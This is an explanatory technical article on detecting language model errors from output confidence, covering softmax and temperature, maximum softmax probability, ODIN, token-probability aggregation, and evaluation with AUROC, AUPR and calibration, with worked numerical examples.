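# Detecting language model errors from output confidence: maximum softmax probability, ODIN and SelfCheckGPT

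## What an error detector predicts and how it is judged

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its false statements usually read as fluently as its true ones, so researchers have developed error detectors, which give each answer or input a score and flag it when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use an output-confidence score, computed from the model's output probabilities or output text. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability the model gives to its most likely option. ODIN uses the same probability after rescaling the model's raw scores and slightly altering the input. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how poorly they support each sentence of the answer being checked. A published result for any of these methods means little unless the reader knows what the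 experimenters wanted the detector to predict and how they scored it.

### From hidden states to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design, the transformer, as a stack of layers through which every token passes. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state at that layer, by combining the list from the layer below with information from earlier tokens. A transformer may have 12 to 96 layers or more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126, and each of its hidden states contains 16,384 numbers.

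To predict the next token, the model takes the final layer's hidden state for the latest token and multiplies it by a large matrix. The product is one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in the Llama model). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

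In a later draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through this step for the opening "So long and thanks for", with a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so it produces the same text every time from the same prompt. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example it would pick "the" about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, which sharpens the distribution when the temperature is below 1 and flattens it when the temperature is above 1.

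| Next token | Logit | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next one. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then "Darwin" a probability of 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.76. An image classifier, by contrast, produces one distribution over a fixed list of classes. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that generating text involves a new distribution at every token and an open-ended range of possible answers. "The model's confidence in its answer"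 therefore has no single obvious definition. The probabilities also don't measure whether an answer is true, because pretraining pushes them towards whatever token came next in the training text, and a false continuation can be likely.

### Wrong answers, hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set detectors two tasks. They had to predict whether a trained classifier would get an example wrong, and whether the example came from a different distribution than the training data. Work on language models has since added hallucination as a third target, and the three overlap less neatly than the terms used in the literature suggest.

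The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer, at least where an answer key exists. A hallucination is generated content that the model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support in the source it should follow. Kang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts or are invented, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions, the supplied context or logical consistency.

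An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, judge each statement against a stated body of evidence, so support is separate from truth. Suppose a model summarises a news story and correctly adds that the company's head office is in Osaka, which the story never mentioned. That statement is true but unfaithful to the story. If the summary also repeats a wrong founding year from the story, that second statement is faithful even though it is false.

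Some wrong answers are not hallucinations. A classifier that labels a positive film review as negative is wrong, but it has not made anything up. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would narrow the term further, to errors stated without appropriate qualification, which excludes a wrong date offered as a guess.

Benchmarks are usually coarser than this. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, used GPT-4o-mini to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then excluded the abstentions. Every remaining response counts as either correct or a hallucination, so the score does not distinguish hallucinations from other errors. Benchmarks also differ in whether they judge a whole response, a sentence, a single claim or a marked stretch of text. In an example from Belikova and Rykov,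 the same prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on the unit the annotators marked and the metric used with it.

When the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs, each example's label describes the question rather than the model's answer. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data, and researchers call the new inputs out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms of shift. A covariate shift changes the input's appearance but not its correct label, as when a cat appears as a cartoon instead of a photograph. The classifier may well still be right. A semantic shift introduces something for which the classifier has no correct label, such as an aeroplane shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Every available answer is then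 wrong, but the network may still be highly confident if the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contain objects from several of its classes, so a classifier trained on ImageNet should be uncertain about their labels. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity of the input, and that a method that measures the first will unavoidably make mistakes when used to detect the second.

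The same holds for questions asked of a language model. Yona and colleagues focus on obscure facts, such as which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. That question is in ordinary English and takes a very common form, but the model may still get it wrong. A badly misspelled request for the capital of France is unusual but easy to answer. A detector that flagged the misspelled question and passed the one about television would be detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

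### Access to the model

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they require. Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels. A black-box detector uses only the generated text. A grey-box detector also uses token probabilities or logits. A white-box detector also uses the model's hidden states, attention weights (which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones) or parameters.

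The levels of access matter mostly for practical reasons. According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities, but white-box methods are typically feasible only for someone who hosts the model locally. Papers label the levels differently, so readers need to check how each paper uses the terms. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), for example, recognises only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box.

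SelfCheckGPT can run as a black-box method and MSP as a grey-box one. ODIN needs white-box access even though its final score is an output probability, because it computes a small change to the input by tracing gradients back through the network (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*).

Kang and colleagues also sort detectors by whether they need one generation or several, and by whether someone must first train them on labelled examples. A method that needs little access to the model may still require much more computation because it draws many samples.

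### AUROC, AUPR and the false positive rate

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures that do not depend on a single threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers the detector flags against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies.

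The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Take six answers, three right and three wrong, each with a confidence score.

| Answer | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.81 |
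| Right | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. The right answer at 0.95 scores higher than all three wrong ones. The right answers at 0.90 and 0.60 each score higher than two wrong ones but lower than the confident error at 0.92. The right answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

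A tied pair counts as half, as the formula in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) specifies. This matters for coarse scores. If the detector reported only whether each score was above or below 0.5, six of the nine pairs would tie and AUROC would fall to 0.67. Ties are also common when a score counts how many of five samples agree with an answer, because it has only six possible values.

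Research on unfamiliar inputs often reports a different figure, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. Liang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so a true positive is a familiar input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an unfamiliar input that it accepts. *In or Out?* (2023) describes setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measuring the fraction of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Lower is better, and random scoring gives about 95%. In the example of six answers, with right answers standing in for familiar inputs, the detector must accept all three right answers, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. It then also accepts the error at 0.92, one of the three errors, so the rate is one in three.

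AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. In the six-answer example, the detector flags the least confident answers first. The first two flags, at 0.40 and 0.55, both catch errors, so precision is 1 after each. The next two flagged answers are right and the fifth is wrong, so precision at the third error is 3/5. Averaging the three precision values, a standard way to compute the area, gives 0.87.

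Now suppose there are ten copies of every right answer. AUROC stays at 0.78 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is unchanged. But the third error now comes after twenty right answers, so precision at that point is 3/23 and AUPR drops to 0.71. The AUPR expected from random guessing falls much further, from 0.50 to 0.09, because it equals the share of positive cases.

An AUPR therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which class counts as positive and its base rate, so Hendrycks and Gimpel print the AUPR of random guessing beside each result. Their classifier of handwritten digits had a 1.69% error rate, so a random detector would have an AUPR of 98% with right answers as the positive class and 1.7% with errors as the positive class. AUROC doesn't change when the classes are swapped and the scores are reversed.

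Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR because they considered AUROC less suitable when one class is much rarer than the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject this widespread view in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that, apart from the fixed base rate, the two measures differ only in how they weight false alarms. AUROC weights them all equally, while AUPR gives more weight to those near the top of the suspect list. AUPR is therefore a reasonable choice when avoiding false alarms is the priority, but not when missing an error is unacceptable, however rare errors are. Their argument seems sound, and it leaves AUROC as the better default for comparing detectors whose use hasn't been decided.

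### Ranking and calibration

Squaring the six scores changes their values but not their order, as the last column of the table shows, so AUROC remains 0.78. Calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency, does change. Half the answers are right, and squaring lowers the average score from 0.72 to 0.56. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between each score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improves from 0.247 to 0.215. Squaring helps here because the original scores were too high. For an underconfident model, it could make calibration worse.

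AUROC does not measure calibration, and it is sometimes chosen for that reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because models often report confidence on an unreliable scale, and because agreement among a few samples is too coarse to read as a probability. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, stresses that an autonomous system that acts on a stated confidence has to be able to rely on the number itself.

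Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. Yona and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Given enough labelled answers, an operator can fit a strictly increasing curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, but the curve keeps the scores in the same order, so an error that scored higher than a correct answer still will.

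When confidence ranks correct answers above errors only weakly, filtering out the errors also discards many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system that errs on 25% of questions. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These losses make Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale for AUROC too generous for an operator who wants to filter out nearly all errors. The scale, which they called debatable, rates 0.70 to 0.80 as "fair" and 0.80 to 0.90 as "good".

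## Maximum softmax probability, from classifiers to generated text

For a classifier, MSP has a simple formula. If the network gives class k the logit zₖ, then

MSP = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The score costs almost nothing, because the classifier computes these probabilities anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for more elaborate detectors to beat, and tested it on images, text and speech.

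### Misleading as a number, useful for ranking

The first set of experiments measured how well MSP ranked the test examples each classifier got right above those it got wrong. All figures in the table are percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is no better than random guessing.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | AUPR for errors (guessing) | Mean MSP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
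| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts by subject | 7.3 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 53 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | 3.7 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 53 (13) | 69 |

The last column shows why MSP is misleading as a confidence level. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%. MSP can still be used to rank answers because right answers usually score even higher. This is the paper's central finding, and it held for every task in the table.

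Even with a high AUROC, many flags are false alarms when errors are rare. For the digit classifier, precision averaged over all levels of recall was 48%, so roughly half the flagged answers would be correct. The classifiers were also small, so the results alone provide little evidence about large networks. The film review classifier, for example, was a linear model that averaged 50-dimensional word vectors.

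The second set of experiments compared familiar test examples with inputs from other sources. MSP separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes, and film reviews from product reviews, with an AUROC of 95 in both cases. Text from a new source was harder to detect when it resembled the training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and showed it posts from five others, AUROC fell to 75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, AUROC was 80 on tweets and only 61 on weblogs, where the tagger's mean MSP was 93%. Weblog prose is closer to newswire than tweets are, so the tagger may well have labelled most of the weblog words correctly even though the source was new to it.

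The digit classifier gave its predicted digit a mean probability of 91% on images of Gaussian noise. MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90, because most real digits scored even higher.

In the speech experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to decide which outputs to count, a choice that also arises with language models. The recogniser predicted a sequence of speech sounds, but at most time steps it assigned high probability to a "blank" symbol, whatever the audio. They therefore removed the blank's logit before applying softmax. MSP then detected speech mixed with street, train or restaurant noise with AUROCs of 98 to 100, and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85.

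They also built a detector that beat the baseline. They tested it on a different speech classifier that coped well with noise, with an error rate of 29.7% on the ordinary test set and 30.4% on distorted speech. The classifier's output probabilities changed too little to be a good sign of unfamiliar audio, and MSP averaged an AUROC of 80. The new detector, which used the network's internal layers and was trained on artificially noised examples, averaged 97.

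### Why the probability saturates

With two classes, softmax gives the top class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one. This probability is 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.88 for 2, 0.982 for 4 and 0.9997 for 8, so doubling the gap from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute high-confidence errors to the fast-growing exponential function in softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. Softmax is a smooth version of a rule that gives 1 to the top class and 0 to the rest, so it seldom spreads probability evenly, even for an input that belongs to no class.

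Saturation doesn't change the order of the two-class scores, but it pushes them so close to 1 that rounding to two decimal places would make many of them tie.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a common family of networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from these units is linear within each of many regions of the input space. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, one logit outgrows the others without limit, so MSP approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows this but doesn't prevent it.

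Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't fully apply to real images, which can't be arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation steps aren't piecewise linear. It shows that a model can be nearly certain about an input completely unlike its training data, but not how often a language model will be.

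### From classes to tokens

In a language model, the tokens in the vocabulary take the place of a classifier's classes. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the next-token distribution is still the simplest and most common baseline for measuring a model's uncertainty.

MSP needs the least adaptation when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models questions from five datasets, each with two phrasings of the prompt. They searched each response for the letter of the chosen option and recorded the MSP at that token. The models were mostly overconfident, but the pattern from 2016 carried over to all but the weakest of them. For the ten most accurate models, MSP ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100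 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing. Average AUROC ranged from 51.8 for Falcon 7B, barely better than guessing, to 85.5 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Even when the answer is a single letter, researchers must decide which outputs count. When Plaut and colleagues found no answer in a response, they set its MSP to zero and marked it wrong. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so A, B, C and D together may receive only a small share. Rescaling that share to sum to one can leave each letter with 0.25, which is no use for ranking.

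A confidence score for a longer answer has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of the n generated tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Under greedy decoding, each of these is the MSP at its step. Under sampling, the model may choose a less probable token, so the chosen token's probability can be lower than the MSP, although *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls that probability the MSP in either case.

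The table lists the usual ways of combining token probabilities. The third column applies them to an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.35 and 0.98. The last column applies them to the same answer with 20 tokens added, each with probability 0.99.

| Score | Formula | 3 tokens | 23 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | (1/n) Σ log pₜ | −0.36 | −0.06 |
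| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ) | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Minimum token probability | min pₜ | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The three middle rows rank answers identically and have the same AUROC, because the geometric mean is the exponential of the length-normalised log-probability and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean. Names vary between papers. Chen and colleagues use "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, without the exponential. *HD-NDEs* (2025) lists the maximum negative log-probability in a sentence, which is the minimum token probability on a negative log scale.

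Entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, and not only the probability of the chosen token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.35, so MSP is 0.35 however the rest is distributed. If two other tokens have 0.33 and 0.32, the entropy is 1.10 (using natural logarithms). If 65 other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.36.

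Researchers score a whole answer by taking the average or the maximum of Hₜ over its tokens. Computing the full entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which an interface may not supply. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) gives a version that needs only the probabilities of the K most probable tokens at each step. It rescales these probabilities to sum to one and computes their entropy. It then divides the entropy by log K, its largest possible value, and subtracts the result from one to get a confidence between 0 and 1.

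### How fluent text hides a doubtful token

In the worked example, suppose the token at 0.35 names the person the question asked about. The geometric mean of the short answer is 0.70, low enough to attract attention. Twenty more tokens of routine prose raise the mean to 0.95, although the name's probability is still 0.35.

The dilution can also reverse a ranking. A second answer of 23 tokens, each with a probability of 0.94, has a geometric mean of 0.94, below the 0.95 of the answer with the doubtful name. A detector based on perplexity would therefore flag the second answer first, even though no alternative to any of its tokens had a probability above 0.06.

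The unnormalised product avoids this dilution, but it falls with every token. An answer of 110 tokens at 0.99 each has a product of 0.33, lower than the 0.34 of the short answer with the doubtful name. Length normalisation is meant to remove this penalty, but it causes the dilution. *Multi-agent decision making* adds that the normalised score is no longer the probability of anything, and can favour longer answers made of common words.

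The minimum token probability avoids dilution completely. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of generated code, gives the intuition that one low-confidence token may be enough to indicate an unreliable output. The minimum suits code because a single wrong symbol can break a program. In prose, a low minimum is often harmless. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may come from a rare but correct name, or from a word split into tokens in an unusual way.

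Their alternative falls between the average and the minimum. It averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages those values for each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest result. If every token in the worked example is a separate word, the lowest pair is the doubtful name and the word after it, which gives (0.35 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.665 with or without the 20 extra tokens.

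Qiao and colleagues tested the scores on four model families of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, AUROC was 39 for perplexity, 75 for the minimum and 84 for the lowest word pair. An AUROC of 39 is worse than guessing, and dilution alone doesn't obviously explain it. The labels may be partly responsible. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it closely matched a reference answer in wording or in an automatic measure of similarity, and a correct answer wrapped in a long sentence could fail both tests. Long answers also tend to have a higher average probability and a lower minimum. If they were marked wrong more often because of their length, perplexity would look bad and the minimum would look good regardless of how well either score detected errors.

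Both simple scores did worse on longer texts labeled by humans. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which annotators marked hallucinations, perplexity reached 47 and the minimum 43. The lowest word pair reached 59, which is still weak. Long responses contain many ordinary places where several words would fit, and any of them can produce the minimum.

### Choosing the tokens that carry the answer

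When most tokens in an answer have nothing to do with the fact in question, one remedy is to score only those that do. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of South Carolina with "It is Columbia" and then continues about government, culture and education. Only "Columbia" answers the question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls such tokens the exact answer tokens and defines them as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards.

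To find these tokens, Orgad and colleagues showed a language model a few worked examples and had it extract the short answer from each long response. They then computed the mean and minimum logit over all the tokens and over the exact answer alone. Because these are logits rather than probabilities, the results are better evidence about which tokens to score than about MSP itself.

| Model and dataset | Minimum, all tokens | Minimum, exact answer | Mean, all tokens | Mean, exact answer |
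|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 63 | 75 | 60 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Math | 51 | 71 | 55 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 59 | 53 | 56 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 74 | 79 | 66 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Math | 75 | 89 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 61 | 61 | 60 | 55 |

The figures are AUROCs in percent. Selecting the answer helped consistently on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in three of the four comparisons on mathematics. It didn't help on Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Discarding irrelevant tokens removes noise from the score, but this only helps if the probabilities of the remaining tokens differ between right and wrong answers. The method also requires a second step to extract the answer, and it ignores everything else in the response.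 If the model names Columbia correctly and then gets the city's history wrong, the score for "Columbia" won't reflect the mistake.

Looking at the token where the answer begins takes less compute. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable candidates for the next token, and compute one minus their normalised entropy. On short factual questions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score had a mean AUROC of 82. It did at least about as well as checking agreement among ten further samples, with roughly one-eleventh of the compute for generation. They did not compare it with the probability of the whole answer, so their experiment does not show whether the first token is better than the product or the minimum of the token probabilities. The score can also miss uncertainty that appears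 after the first token. If a model gives similar probabilities to John Adams and John Quincy Adams, it may still give "John" a probability close to 1, because the names differ only from the next token.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) gives direct evidence that the signal is strongest where an error starts. Snel and Oh recovered the logits for responses in RAGTruth from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model. They compared tokens inside the marked hallucinations, grouped by position, with tokens outside them. Entropy and perplexity gave AUROCs close to 80 for the first token of a hallucination, but only slightly above 50 for later tokens.

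The reason is that a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might wrongly begin with "Alfred Russel". The next token, "Wallace", is then almost certain, because it completes a famous name. The typical hallucination in this dataset was six to eight tokens long, so an average over all its tokens would mostly reflect tokens that give little sign of the error. Snel and Oh also found that the first-token signal varied greatly between responses, which makes it hard to set a single threshold.

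Scoring only selected tokens and averaging over tokens are both special cases of one formula. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the relevance-weighted score as exp(Σ wₜ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of token t and wₜ is its weight. If every weight is 1, the score is the product of the token probabilities. If every weight is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, it is their geometric mean. Weights of 1 for the answer tokens and 0 for the rest give the product over the answer tokens alone.

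Their experiments show that when selecting tokens improves calibration, the selected tokens' probabilities aren't necessarily informative. An existing method, UQAC, follows attention weights back from the final answer to select the relevant tokens in a chain of reasoning, then multiplies their probabilities. On mathematics problems, it was better calibrated on average than the geometric mean over the whole text, which was badly overconfident. But when the researchers kept the selected tokens and replaced all their probabilities with one constant, calibration generally improved further, even though the score then depended only on how many tokens UQAC had selected. The researchers measured calibration, so the result doesn't settle whether the selected probabilities are good for ranking.

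### Competition between tokens and the truth of a claim

The product of the token probabilities is the chance that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no other restrictions, would produce exactly this text from this prompt. The 0.34 in the worked example means that about one sample in three would begin with those three tokens. At a single step, MSP measures how far the most likely token is ahead of the alternatives, given the text so far, but neither number is the probability that a claim is true.

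The maximum softmax probability can be low because several continuations are equally good. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked a Llama 2 model to name a US president. The most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. The probability may also be split between different wordings of one answer, a problem that methods based on repeated sampling try to solve. The maximum can also be high when the correct answer is unknown. The same Llama 2 model gave a high probability to its answer about the future of the universe, which physics hasn't settled. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

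A token's probability depends on the text before it, which matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that token scores are 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning. The model has usually written its conclusion by the time it gives the final answer. If the reasoning ends with a wrong total of 42, the final answer "42" can have a probability close to 1 because it mostly repeats that total. A high score for the answer then shows that it agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong.

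Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to softmax, which discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In their view, the discarded size indicates how much evidence the model gathered in training. Several high logits would mean that the model has learned several suitable answers, while uniformly low logits would mean that it has learned none. They therefore compute a separate uncertainty score from the size of the largest logits.

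A weak point in the argument is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss alone doesn't determine how high the logits should be. Ma and colleagues reply that training constrains the scale in practice, and rewrite the loss to include a term that penalises large logits. But the rewritten loss equals the original, so the other terms must exactly cancel any change in that penalty when every logit shifts equally.

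The multiple-choice experiments provide a partial test, because Plaut and colleagues also ranked answers by the largest raw logit. The largest logit had a lower average AUROC than MSP for 10 of the 12 models whose logits they could obtain. With Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 72.6 for the logit and 81.7 for MSP. But those questions had only one correct letter, so the comparison doesn't cover the case Ma and colleagues had in mind, in which many answers are right and each has a low probability.

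## ODIN: rescaled probabilities and a small push to the input

Liang, Li and Srikant designed ODIN, short for "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks", to detect unfamiliar images using an already trained classifier. It changes every pixel of the image by a tiny amount, then computes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at a much higher temperature than usual. With a temperature of 1 and no change to the pixels, ODIN is identical to MSP.

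### The algorithm

Let f₁(x) to f_N(x) be the classifier's logits for an image x, one for each of N classes. ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, the size of the pixel change ε, and a threshold δ.

1. Compute the probability of each class at temperature T, and note the most probable class ŷ:

   Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

2. Trace gradients back through the network to find out, for each pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the log-probability of ŷ. Then move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

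   x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T))

3. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and compute its highest probability, again at temperature T. Accept the image as familiar if this exceeds δ, and flag it otherwise.

The predicted label still comes from the original image, so ODIN doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. ODIN takes more computation than MSP because each image needs two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, rather than a single forward pass.

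The second step reverses a known attack, in which small pixel changes lower the probability of the correct label until the classifier makes a mistake. ODIN instead raises the probability of the label the classifier has chosen, so it doesn't need to know the correct one.

### Why a high temperature measures the average gap

Write Δᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_ŷ/T) gives

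S_ŷ(x; T) = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ/T)

When T is large compared with the gaps, every exponent is close to zero, and exp(−Δᵢ/T) is approximately 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²). Substituting this into the sum gives

S_ŷ(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − (N − 1) · [U₁/T − U₂/(2T²)])

Here U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and each of the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. The U₂ term shrinks faster than the U₁ term as T grows, so at a high enough temperature the score ranks images by U₁ alone. Liang and colleagues prove that the detector's error rate then levels off at a constant. In their experiments, raising the temperature above about 100 made little difference.

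The ODIN paper also suggests why removing U₂ helps. On the networks tested, familiar images tended to have a larger U₁ than unfamiliar ones, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, familiar ones also tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their score. For a photograph of a dog, for example, the logit for "cat" was close to the logit for "dog", while those for "car" and "truck" were far below, so the gaps were very uneven. An image from outside the training classes produced one high logit and fairly level others. A high temperature keeps the uneven gaps from lowering the dog photograph's score.

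The same property makes a high temperature questionable for detecting errors. Suppose a four-class classifier produces the logits (10, 9, 0, 0) for one image and (5, 0, 0, 0) for another. The first image has gaps of 1, 10 and 10, so U₁ is 7. The second has three gaps of 5, so U₁ is 5.

| Temperature | Top probability, logits (10, 9, 0, 0) | Top probability, logits (5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
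| 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 1000 | 0.2513 | 0.2509 |

At a temperature of 1, the first image looks far more doubtful because its second class has a probability of 0.27. Above a temperature of about 4.8, the order reverses and the first image gets the higher score. That may be the right order for finding unfamiliar images, since a photo of a dog that could pass for a cat is still an ordinary photo. But for checking whether the label is right, a plausible second class is the main warning sign, and a high temperature averages it together with implausible classes.

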